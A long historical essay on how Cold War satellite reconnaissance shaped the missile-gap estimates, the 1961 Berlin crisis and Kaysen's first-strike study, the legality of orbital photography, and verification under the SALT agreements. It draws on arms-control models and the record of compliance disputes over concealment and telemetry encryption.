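Muszyński-Sulima credits the drop in the estimate to 10–25 launchers to the single Corona mission of August 1960, but that estimate appeared thirteen months later and depended on much more evidence. The August film contained no direct evidence of missile deployment. A satellite launched in December took the first pictures of a missile site outside the test range. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no intercontinental missiles. The analysts did not want to rely on his word alone, and in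 June they still estimated that there were 50 to 100 launchers.

Better photographs that summer settled most of the argument. They showed three missile complexes, at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, that were still under construction and not ready to fire. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of the September estimate, reports that the launch pads closely resembled a new pair at Tyuratam, which seemed to be meant for a smaller missile still in testing. The existing missile was huge and awkward to deploy, so the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for its successor.

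Air Force intelligence disagreed because it thought the Soviet Union could adapt the same pads for the old missile. It also argued that such an aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force, but Khrushchev was using his threats to hide his weakness.

The September estimate removed the most urgent reason for alarm. Analysts now called the Soviet intercontinental force "only a limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. America's allies in Europe had no such reassurance, because the same photographs supported an estimate of 250 to 300 shorter-range missile launchers, most within range of NATO countries.

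The effect on American armament is less clear. Muszyński-Sulima points out that military spending then fell as a share of the economy, but that can happen in a growing economy without any cut in weapons. By his figures, the United States had more than 800 intercontinental missiles by 1964, while the Soviet Union had fewer than 200. Better information removed the argument for a crash programme to catch up and probably helped Kennedy resist demands for an even larger force, but it did not stop the buildup he had already begun.

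### When an empty picture became evidence

The dispute with the Air Force centered on the difficulty of showing that missiles were absent, which Bird and Bird call proving a negative. A photograph could prove that a missile site existed, but photographs of empty forest could not rule out sites elsewhere. In September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they set the top of their range at 25 partly to allow for any complexes they had missed.

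By 1968, U.S. analysts felt able to state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, they were confident that Corona would have photographed any that existed.

That confidence depended on how slowly the Soviet Union built. The agencies had estimated in 1961 that a complex took about two years to build, or perhaps 18 months with practice, so many satellites would pass over before it was finished. If each mission has an even chance of photographing a particular site clearly, two missions will both miss it a quarter of the time, but ten will all miss it only about once in a thousand times. This assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. If the builders camouflage the site, every mission may fail for the same reason, and ten pictures showing nothing are then little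 better evidence than one.

The 1968 judgment was also limited to new complexes, and in those years the Soviet Union was rapidly adding silos to existing ones.

### Berlin, September 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev set a December deadline for a German peace treaty that would have changed the status of West Berlin, where American, British and French troops were stationed. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August. If fighting broke out, NATO's ground forces might lose, and Kennedy would then have to choose between defeat and nuclear war.

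Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought the existing war plan was useless for that purpose. In the White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (5 September 1961), he noted that the American forces on alert were expected to kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 per cent. An attack that large would also give the Soviet Union enough warning to retaliate. He asked the military to study a much smaller first strike, aimed at the weapons that could reach the United States.

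An annex sketched how the attack might work. It listed 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields where Soviet bombers could stop on the way to America, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. Strikes on the 26 airfields could be delayed by an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Because 21 of the American bombers could each hit two points, 41 bombers would be enough. Fifty-five would set out, to allow for losses, and they would cross the border separately and at low altitude to avoid radar. All the first bombs would fall within fifteen minutes. The annex estimated Soviet deaths from the first wave at probably not much more than 500,000, and possibly under a million.

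A plan like this made sense only if the United States knew where the weapons were and had reason to think there were few of them. According to the memorandum, the plan would need complete and up-to-date information about the targets. The September estimate, finished sixteen days later, gave further encouragement by describing the new missile complexes as unprotected and "highly vulnerable to attack", with pairs of launch pads only three or four nautical miles apart.

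Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask whether a limited first strike was feasible. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, passed on the questions. On 20 September General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy he doubted that the Soviet Union had as few as 20 launch pads. Power wanted to resume U-2 flights and advised that, if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan, which Burr reads as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's alternative.

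Muszyński-Sulima claims that Corona ended serious discussion of a preventive strike. Kaysen's study is hard to reconcile with this claim. His proposal was for a crisis that had already turned violent, not for an attack in peacetime, but it shows that knowledge of Soviet weakness could make a first strike look more practical.

The likely American losses from launching a first strike, F in the earlier example, were still enormous. According to the annex, there might be more missile sites than expected, some bombers might already be in the air with bombs on board, and submarines could fire from the sea. Even a few megatons reaching American cities might kill between 5 and 13 million people. The Soviet Union was safer in 1961 because the Americans could not be sure they had found all its weapons. Full coverage would have reassured Washington most, but it would also have removed some of that doubt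 before Soviet forces were secure enough to do without it.

### Calling Khrushchev's bluff

On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Kennedy had approved the speech. According to the excerpts in Time, Gilpatric spoke of American "nuclear superiority" and listed hundreds of bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. He said that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, but he gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites.

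Burr thinks Kennedy wanted Gilpatric's speech to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days earlier, so the speech can't have been the reason, but he did learn from it that his bluff had failed. Gilpatric presented American strength as a guarantee against attack. From the same comparison, a Soviet general could have concluded that if the United States would have that much left after being hit, it would have far more if it struck first.

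In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that he wanted to quickly correct the imbalance that Gilpatric had announced. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers. According to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviet Union had 38 intercontinental launchers in mid-1962, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could hit the United States.

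Ellsberg (2022), in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an excerpt from his memoir, accepted some of the blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis. He had helped with the speech as a Pentagon consultant, but he had no inside knowledge of Khrushchev's reasons.

Other historians give more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba. In *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Soviet records to argue that he feared losing his new ally. The United States had already tried to invade Cuba, using Cuban exiles, at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Notes from the Soviet leadership's discussion in May 1962 describe the missiles as a way to help Cuba hold out, but also call the plan an offensive policy. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* draws on the historian Philip Nash to stress another cause, the 15 American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which could reach the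 Soviet Union.

These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The missile numbers are good evidence that Soviet inferiority mattered. The evidence that Gilpatric's speech mattered is weaker, because it rests mainly on timing, and seven months passed before the decision to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, but after October 1961 he could no longer expect the Americans to overestimate them. That may have made him more willing to place missiles near Florida instead of relying on an exaggerated force at home.

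### What the cameras missed

Satellites were better at finding installations that took two years to build than at following events that happened in a day, because their film took days to arrive. In late September 1961 Lemnitzer told Kennedy that Soviet crews on alert could launch a fuelled missile in 5 to 10 minutes, and that crews on routine standby needed no more than three hours. Kaysen worried that if American bombers took off on a false alarm, commanders might refuse to believe it was false, because recalled aircraft would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Corona photographs could not have reached Washington in time to help them decide whether the alarm was real.

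During the Cuban missile crisis, clouds spoiled the pictures from a satellite whose targets included Cuba, and a U-2 found the missiles. Corona was more useful over Eastern Europe, where Muszyński-Sulima reports that its pictures showed no major preparations for war. This helped Kennedy judge that Moscow was not about to widen the conflict. In August 1968, a satellite photographed Soviet forces massing around Czechoslovakia, but the film reached the interpreters only after the invasion had begun. The United States did not have a satellite that sent pictures down electronically until December 1976, and even then a truck could change location between passes.

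Satellites could photograph only the outside of weapons and buildings. In 1961 interpreters could count the launch pads at a medium-range missile site but could not tell which missile it would use or whether it was fully operational. They inferred from other evidence that each launcher probably had two spare missiles. Later, when one missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets, a photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads were inside.

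Soviet plans were even harder to determine. The September 1961 estimate correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. But it gave no figure beyond that date, and the analysts thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many they wanted. Later in the decade, even with far better photographs, American forecasters repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, as Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in the 1970s. They could count the silos under construction but had to guess when the Soviet Union would stop starting new ones.

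## Why was photography from orbit tolerated?

By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had rejected Open Skies and most proposals for inspectors, and had shot down a U-2. American satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory regularly. The Soviet Union raised legal objections only until 1963, then dropped them and launched more satellites of its own, without conceding that the photography was lawful.

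### The argument about law

Sputnik 1, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, set the precedent for satellites crossing borders. It circled the Earth about every hour and a half, passing over most of the world's countries without their permission, and none protested. This suited the Eisenhower administration, which had been planning a small scientific satellite since 1955, partly so that a reconnaissance satellite could later follow without a dispute over borders. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

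A country controls the airspace above its territory, so U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had violated Soviet sovereignty. No treaty fixed how high airspace extended, but *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 survey of the dispute by the lawyer Joseph Soraghan, found broad agreement that any boundary lay no higher than the lowest altitude at which a satellite could stay in orbit. If the Soviet Union had also claimed the space above that altitude, the same rule would have meant that Sputnik violated the sovereignty of the countries it passed over.

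Soviet diplomats objected to what the satellites did, not to where they flew. Khrushchev had at first seemed unconcerned. By Eisenhower's account, he said in Paris in May 1960 that his complaint was about aircraft and that anyone was free to photograph the Soviet Union from a satellite. But in June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration on space that would have condemned using satellites to gather intelligence on foreign territory. Its delegates argued that military reconnaissance was not a peaceful use of space, and that spying on a state's secrets violated its sovereignty wherever the observer was.

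The Americans replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, so military satellites could be peaceful. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore, a US delegate, told a UN committee that observation from space was as lawful as observation from the high seas, which Soviet ships also practised. Soraghan thought the Americans had the better case. Nearly every country punishes spies under its own laws, but governments had not treated spying as a wrong for which one state owed another redress. He also pointed out that the Soviet doctrine would let a government forbid others to look at anything it chose to call secret.

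Khrushchev argued, more practically, that only a country planning to strike first needed to know exactly where missile bases were. Soraghan answered that the victim of a first strike would need the same information to hit the missiles the attacker had held back. That is true, but the Soviet government could not tell which use the Americans intended. Kaysen's 1961 study of a limited first strike on Soviet bases shows that the Soviet worry was reasonable.

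Soviet delegates were still calling satellite photography illegal in the spring of 1963, and the jurist Yevgeny Korovin repeated the charge in September. Soraghan found no such statement after that, although Soviet writers went on denouncing American spy satellites. In December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a set of principles for space that did not mention reconnaissance.

The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed in January 1967, does not mention reconnaissance either. It makes space free for every country to explore and use. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes but does not apply that rule to orbits around the Earth. India, Argentina and other countries wanted a broader rule, but both superpowers declined. The vague wording let them continue taking photographs and left Moscow free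 to revive its objection.

### Why did Moscow stop objecting?

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union had begun to value its own satellites. Soraghan cites a count of three reported Soviet reconnaissance satellites in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. Shortly before he lost power in October 1964, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet satellites were constantly photographing American military installations. During arms talks in 1970, the US side noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability", according to The Space Review.

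The timing fits this explanation only loosely, however. The first successful Zenit flew in April 1962, weeks before the Soviet Union asked the UN to condemn such flights. Perhaps Soviet leaders needed a regular supply of photographs before they saw their worth, but no available record settles this. A ban that both sides obeyed would also still have favoured Moscow, which had less to learn from photographs, but Washington was never going to accept one. Without a ban, a Soviet government that was launching a reconnaissance satellite every month or so had little to gain from complaining.

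American satellites were also hard to stop. A U-2 flew at about 20 kilometres, while a Corona satellite flew at 160 kilometres or more, at nearly 8 kilometres a second. The Soviet Union did not intercept a target in orbit until 1968. A nuclear explosion in space might have disabled American satellites earlier, but it would have damaged Soviet ones too. An American test in July 1962 damaged several satellites, including one the United States had launched for Britain.

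This explains why the Soviet Union did not shoot the satellites down in the early 1960s, but not why Soviet lawyers stopped objecting to them. A legal complaint had no downside and might have justified an attack once a weapon was ready. The Soviet Union also did not attack American satellites after it had an interceptor.

The silence began soon after the superpowers set up a hotline between their capitals and agreed to ban most nuclear tests, so it may have been part of a wider attempt to improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis. Soraghan suggested another possibility, that Moscow wanted to keep its options open for its own military projects in space.

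Whatever their motive, Soviet leaders had to do very little to tolerate satellites. Under Open Skies they would have had to admit each aircraft, approve its route and explain to their officers why Americans were allowed to photograph their airfields. Satellites passed overhead whether Soviet leaders agreed or not, and the leaders could tolerate them without announcing a change of policy.

### The "fact of" reconnaissance

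The US government made its satellites easier to tolerate by saying as little as possible about them. In 1962 the Defense Department stopped using the public names of its reconnaissance satellites and sharply cut the information it released. Officials would not even confirm that the United States conducted satellite reconnaissance. They had seen Khrushchev put up with U-2 flights for four years, then turn one into an international crisis once the world knew about it. If Washington boasted about its satellites, he might feel obliged to act against them, and other countries might object too.

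American satellite photography was not a well-kept secret. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in Nashville, in remarks he meant to be off the record, that space photography had shown American guesses about the number of Soviet missiles were far too high. He said the United States had been building things it did not need. Newspapers printed the remarks, and the Soviet government did not make an issue of them.

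The prospect of an arms treaty made the silence harder to maintain. Members of Congress would want to know how the United States would catch a violation, and the answer was classified. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a solution in a top-secret letter to the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency. The enclosed paper, described in The Space Review, called for an open satellite system used only to check compliance with a treaty. Neither country would have to reveal what its secret satellites could do. If one of those satellites found a violation, the United States could base its public accusation on the open system.

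The administration did not adopt Paine's plan. The two governments instead referred to "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites, radars and listening posts without naming them. The phrase let them protect the satellites in the 1972 agreements while declining to discuss them.

President Jimmy Carter ended the official silence on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He was negotiating a second strategic arms treaty and needed to persuade a doubtful public that the United States could verify it. He said that photo-reconnaissance satellites helped to monitor arms agreements and made the world more stable, but he released no pictures.

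The speech caused little trouble abroad, but that is weak evidence that the secrecy had never been necessary. By 1978 the superpowers had been photographing each other for sixteen years and had protected the practice by treaty for six. A similar speech in 1962, when Soviet diplomats were trying to outlaw the satellites, might have caused much more trouble. American officials believed it would have, though there is little other evidence for this.

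### A model of how much access is enough

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more general account of why states accept some monitoring and refuse the rest. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find limits that leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals fail to agree on such limits because access that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is insufficient because enough inspectors could expose almost any cheating.

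In their model, one country, here called the builder, might arm in secret, and another, the observer, might respond by attacking or by arming too.

 In each round the observer offers a settlement of whatever they are disputing. The builder decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the observer still detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later rounds, the builder will keep its promise if

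[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the observer can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw as a punishment. G is how much better off the builder would be with the new weapons than under that punishment.

Suppose, for illustration, that an investment costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, that the weapons would be worth 20 to the builder, and that a deal saves 5. Cheating has an expected gain of 3, and to deter it the observer must detect at least half of the failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, the expected gain is 5 and the observer must detect every failed attempt. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

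If the observer's own spies and satellites can meet that standard, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise the builder has to admit inspectors, and what they learn must not make an attack worthwhile for the observer. In the first version of the example, the builder could gain 3 by shutting the inspectors out and then arming, so the deal must give it at least 3 of the 5 saved. That leaves at most 2 for the observer, which would do better to attack if the inspectors' discoveries improved its prospects in a conflict by more than 2. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating but not enough to invite an attack.

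A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of guilt, as it was in 1955. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state stays closed even when everyone knows it will arm, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. They think American officials were wrong to take Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes but also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

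### Why satellites avoided the problem

Inspectors have to find a safe level of access between those two limits, but satellites largely avoid the trade-off. They were already photographing Soviet missile fields, so a treaty that relied on the photographs exposed little new. The photographs could still help an attacker, as they had in 1961, but the Soviet Union could no longer prevent that by refusing to sign.

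A similar arrangement had been possible for battleships between the world wars. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily spot it in the dockyard. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to war and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain objected to inspectors because they would discover how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

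Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War attempts to limit nuclear missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze that would have required inspections, and the talks failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in 1969 and produced the 1972 agreements without any inspections. They attribute the later success to better satellites. An episode described in The Space Review supports this explanation. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled the Hexagon satellite to save money, then restored it after a CIA official showed that the American proposals for SALT depended on its photographs.

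The missile balance had also changed. In 1964 the United States was still far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States. Moscow would have had a good reason to refuse the 1964 proposal and accept the 1972 one even if satellite cameras had stayed the same.

Historians have also found political motives that the model leaves out. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought military advantage as well as stability in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. This is a fair answer to the claim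 that ambition rules out agreement, but it does not show that the timing of agreement depended on monitoring. Parity and politics made SALT attractive to the superpowers, and satellites probably made it possible.

### Three inspections or seven?

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, because satellites and other distant instruments were not enough to verify a ban on underground tests. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but seismologists of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

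In December 1962 Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. The Soviet Union would not go above three, and the two sides never agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search or what equipment they could bring.

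In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty required no inspections. That October the United States launched the first of its Vela satellites, which looked for nuclear explosions in space and, in later versions, in the atmosphere. The Space Review calls them, in effect, the first satellites used to verify a treaty.

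The outcome fits the model well, because the superpowers banned the tests they could detect from outside and failed to ban those they could detect only with access. Khrushchev's memoirs also fit, since he recalled fearing that inspectors travelling around the country would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, and that this might encourage an attack.

It is harder to explain why the two sides could not compromise on five inspections a year. Suppose that instruments recorded 40 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. A secret test would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being inspected with three visits and a 17.5 per cent chance with seven. The four extra visits would have made cheating riskier, but as escorted trips to remote sites they would have revealed little about Soviet missiles. Politics seems a better explanation for the final gap. Kennedy doubted that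 the Senate would accept fewer inspections, and Khrushchev felt that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, only for the Americans to demand more.

### Silos and laboratories

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why some technologies are easier to control than others. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring a treaty needs. They also looked at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets the monitors might learn.

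Missile silos are easy to identify because they are large and stay in one place, and by the late 1960s they looked quite different from spacecraft launch pads. Long-range rockets also have few uses, so examining them reveals little about the rest of the economy. Biotechnology is much harder to monitor. A dangerous microbe can't be seen from outside a building, and the equipment that grows it may also make vaccines. Inspectors would have to enter laboratories and drug factories, where they could also learn valuable commercial secrets.

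This comparison suggests another reason why the 1964 freeze failed. Soviet missiles and space rockets then shared boosters and launch facilities, so the United States wanted to inspect both. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem was solved more by later differences between the two kinds of rocket than by better cameras. Both explanations can be true, since an analyst needs a visible difference and a photograph sharp enough to show it.

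Governments sometimes sign treaties on weapons that are hard to monitor. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging whether a country can rely on an agreement than for predicting whether it will sign one.

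### When better monitoring is better spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman warns that improved sensors can make agreements harder to reach. A drone that inspects one missile base could change course to photograph another, and its owner might have to reveal secret details of the drone to prove that it won't. She expects a similar problem if inspectors use AI to analyse what they collect. The country under inspection could no longer be sure which pieces of information were harmless, and the inspectors would not want to show it their software.

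Her warning applies to new sensors that a country must choose to let in. In her discussion of satellites, she argues that sensors that need no permission make agreements more likely, because the other country is exposed to them whether it signs or not.

Even then, negotiators can sometimes design a sensor that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. Soviet officials refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States later proposed monitoring a single missile plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still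 have hidden some violations elsewhere, but both governments judged the risk acceptable and signed the treaty in December 1987.

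## What did the bans on interference and concealment forbid, and did they hold?

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that relied on satellites instead of inspectors to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against nuclear missiles to two areas, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. For five years, the Interim Agreement barred new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped missile launchers on submarines. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, quotes Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger telling Congress that limits on defences would also reduce the incentive to build more offensive missiles.

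Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set the same rules for monitoring. There is no public evidence that either government ever attacked a satellite the other was using for verification. The promise not to hide weapons from those satellites caused far more trouble.

### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

In the first paragraph, each country agreed to verify the treaty with its own national technical means, used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". In doing so, the Soviet Union accepted remote sensors as a legitimate way to check a treaty. The paragraph did not say which legal principles applied, but they would have ruled out a U-2 flight through Soviet airspace.

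In the second paragraph, each side promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", as long as those means operated lawfully. In its letter explaining the agreements to Nixon, the State Department (1972) gave interference with an orbiting satellite as an example of what this banned.

The third paragraph prohibited "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". It covered only what the agreements limited, so either country could still hide its tanks or a type of missile that neither agreement restricted. Its last sentence exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

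The negotiators left the key terms undefined and did not say whether interference included jamming a satellite's radio or dazzling its camera for a few seconds, how to prove that concealment was deliberate, or whether the bans would still apply in wartime.

Some of this vagueness was useful. Sidney Graybeal, an American official who had handled complaints under the SALT I agreements, warned in a closed hearing that a government given an exact limit could design around it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). He was glad that the ban on concealment was broad, because it let Washington object to practices nobody had foreseen in 1972.

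### The dispute over current practices

To remove one uncertainty, the American negotiators planned to say for the record that the first paragraph would not require either side to change how it currently operated its national technical means. The Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent, which would have let the United States claim that the Soviet Union had accepted satellite photography as both countries then practised it.

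On 2 February 1972 the Soviet delegation changed its mind. If the Americans made their statement, it would reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation. According to The Space Review, American officials could not agree on what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, and the office of the secretary of defense wanted at least a formal American statement. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency wanted no statement about legality. They may have thought an open disagreement would do more harm than silence.

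Major Harold Coyle followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites. He noted a fear that without the statement, Moscow might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in other countries.

The signed text contains no such sentence about satellites. The State Department nevertheless told Nixon that the first paragraph required no change in current operating practices, a reading the Soviet Union had declined to endorse. This lack of agreement seems to have done little harm. In 1979 the State Department published a list of Soviet complaints under the agreements, and none concerned American satellites.

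### A private place to complain

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission under Article XIII. It had one American and one Soviet commissioner, each with a deputy and advisers, and met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise a possible violation or anything it found ambiguous, and the other could volunteer information to explain it. The commissioners could also discuss unintended interference, such as a radio transmission that disrupted a satellite's signals. The commission had no judge and could not impose penalties.

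The commission's proceedings were private. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders decided the agreements were collapsing. It also helped each government complain without publicly revealing how much its sensors could detect. Graybeal wanted Moscow to remain unsure of this, because a government that doesn't know what its rival can see has to be more careful about cheating. But the American public had to take the commission's success largely on trust. When the United States published a paper on compliance in 1978, the Soviet Union objected.

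A dispute over a Soviet radar shows how the process worked. Some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would adapt the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, to shoot down nuclear missiles. To prevent such conversions, the ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode".

A Pentagon paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, gives the best account of the dates. During Soviet missile tests in 1973, American sensors picked up a signal that resembled the SA-5 radar's. In April 1974, analysts linked the signal to missiles re-entering the atmosphere. By early 1975, they were reasonably confident that the SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles in flight.

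A working group of officials from several agencies reviewed this kind of evidence and sent serious cases to a more senior panel. The president decided whether to complain. The American delegation brought up the radar in February 1975, near the end of a special session in Geneva.

At the next session, which began in March, the Soviet delegates denied testing any air-defence radar in the forbidden way. They said they were using the SA-5 radar to take measurements at the test range, which the treaty allowed. American sensors had not detected the activity since late February. In late April the United States said it assumed both sides now agreed that an operational air-defence radar should not track missiles in this way, and it offered to close the matter. The Soviet side later said the issue was settled.

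Washington therefore got what it wanted without forcing Moscow to admit anything. The timing suggests that the complaint worked, although the Soviet engineers may simply have finished their tests. American officials never established what the tracking was for. They could leave the question open because turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have taken many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system.

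### Roofs, nets and submarine hulls

The Soviet Union had a good complaint of its own. American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos while they worked on them. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but in 1973 the crews began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for up to four weeks. Soviet analysts could not tell from satellite photographs what the Americans were doing underneath.

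The United States said that the shelters protected the work from bad weather and were an existing practice, in use since 1962. Graybeal still thought the shelters were the only legitimate concern the Soviet side had raised. In 1977 the Americans made them almost 50 per cent smaller, but the Soviet delegates said that they still blocked the view. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, not to put shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The dispute took about six years to settle, partly because the ban covered only "deliberate" concealment, and a shelter blocks a camera whatever its purpose.

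A substantial increase in Soviet concealment around missile programmes in 1974 worried American officials. The Pentagon paper attached to Connor lists activities at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at an ABM test site, and covers on sections of submarine hulls. The Soviet delegates answered that none of this broke the agreements and that American shipyards also covered their submarines. The Pentagon conceded that none of it had prevented verification. By April 1975, American analysts no longer saw the concealment expanding.

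In 1977 the Soviet Union stretched a large net over a silo at a test range. Its delegates said the Interim Agreement did not apply to this work, but the Soviet Union removed the net after the Americans complained. As with the radar, it changed what it was doing without accepting the American interpretation.

Critics of the agreements thought American officials were too easily satisfied. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the ambiguities in the 1972 agreements were deliberate and served Soviet plans for new weapons. In one case that supports this, Soviet negotiators refused to define a "heavy" missile, and the Soviet Union then replaced a light missile with the SS-19, which had about 50 per cent more volume. Washington had stated its own definition in 1972, but Moscow had never accepted it. This was good evidence that the Soviet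 Union would use any freedom the text allowed, but not that it was hiding missiles, since American analysts could see what it was deploying.

### Missiles that report in code

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. The United States recorded these signals, called telemetry, from ships, aircraft, satellites and ground stations, and used them to estimate how a missile performed and how much weight it could carry. The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry.

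In 1979 the State Department said that encrypting telemetry would violate the Interim Agreement only if it impeded verification, and that it had not done so. This reading was reasonable because the Interim Agreement limited launchers, which analysts could count in photographs. SALT II, signed that June, also limited the size of missiles and the number of warheads they carried. Photographs of closed silos could not show either, so telemetry became much more important.

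SALT II prohibited encrypting telemetry when doing so impeded verification, but the two sides did not specify which measurements had to remain readable. If Washington demanded a particular signal, it would reveal to Moscow that it could intercept that signal and lacked the same information from another source. Graybeal called this a "slippery slope" and expected telemetry to be one of the commission's most dangerous subjects.

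The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would respect it. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking this commitment by encrypting telemetry from new missiles. When Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, the administration refused to tell them. The question suited a government that wanted to keep encrypting, but the refusal also made it hard for the Soviets to comply, because they didn't know exactly which data the Americans expected them to leave unencrypted.

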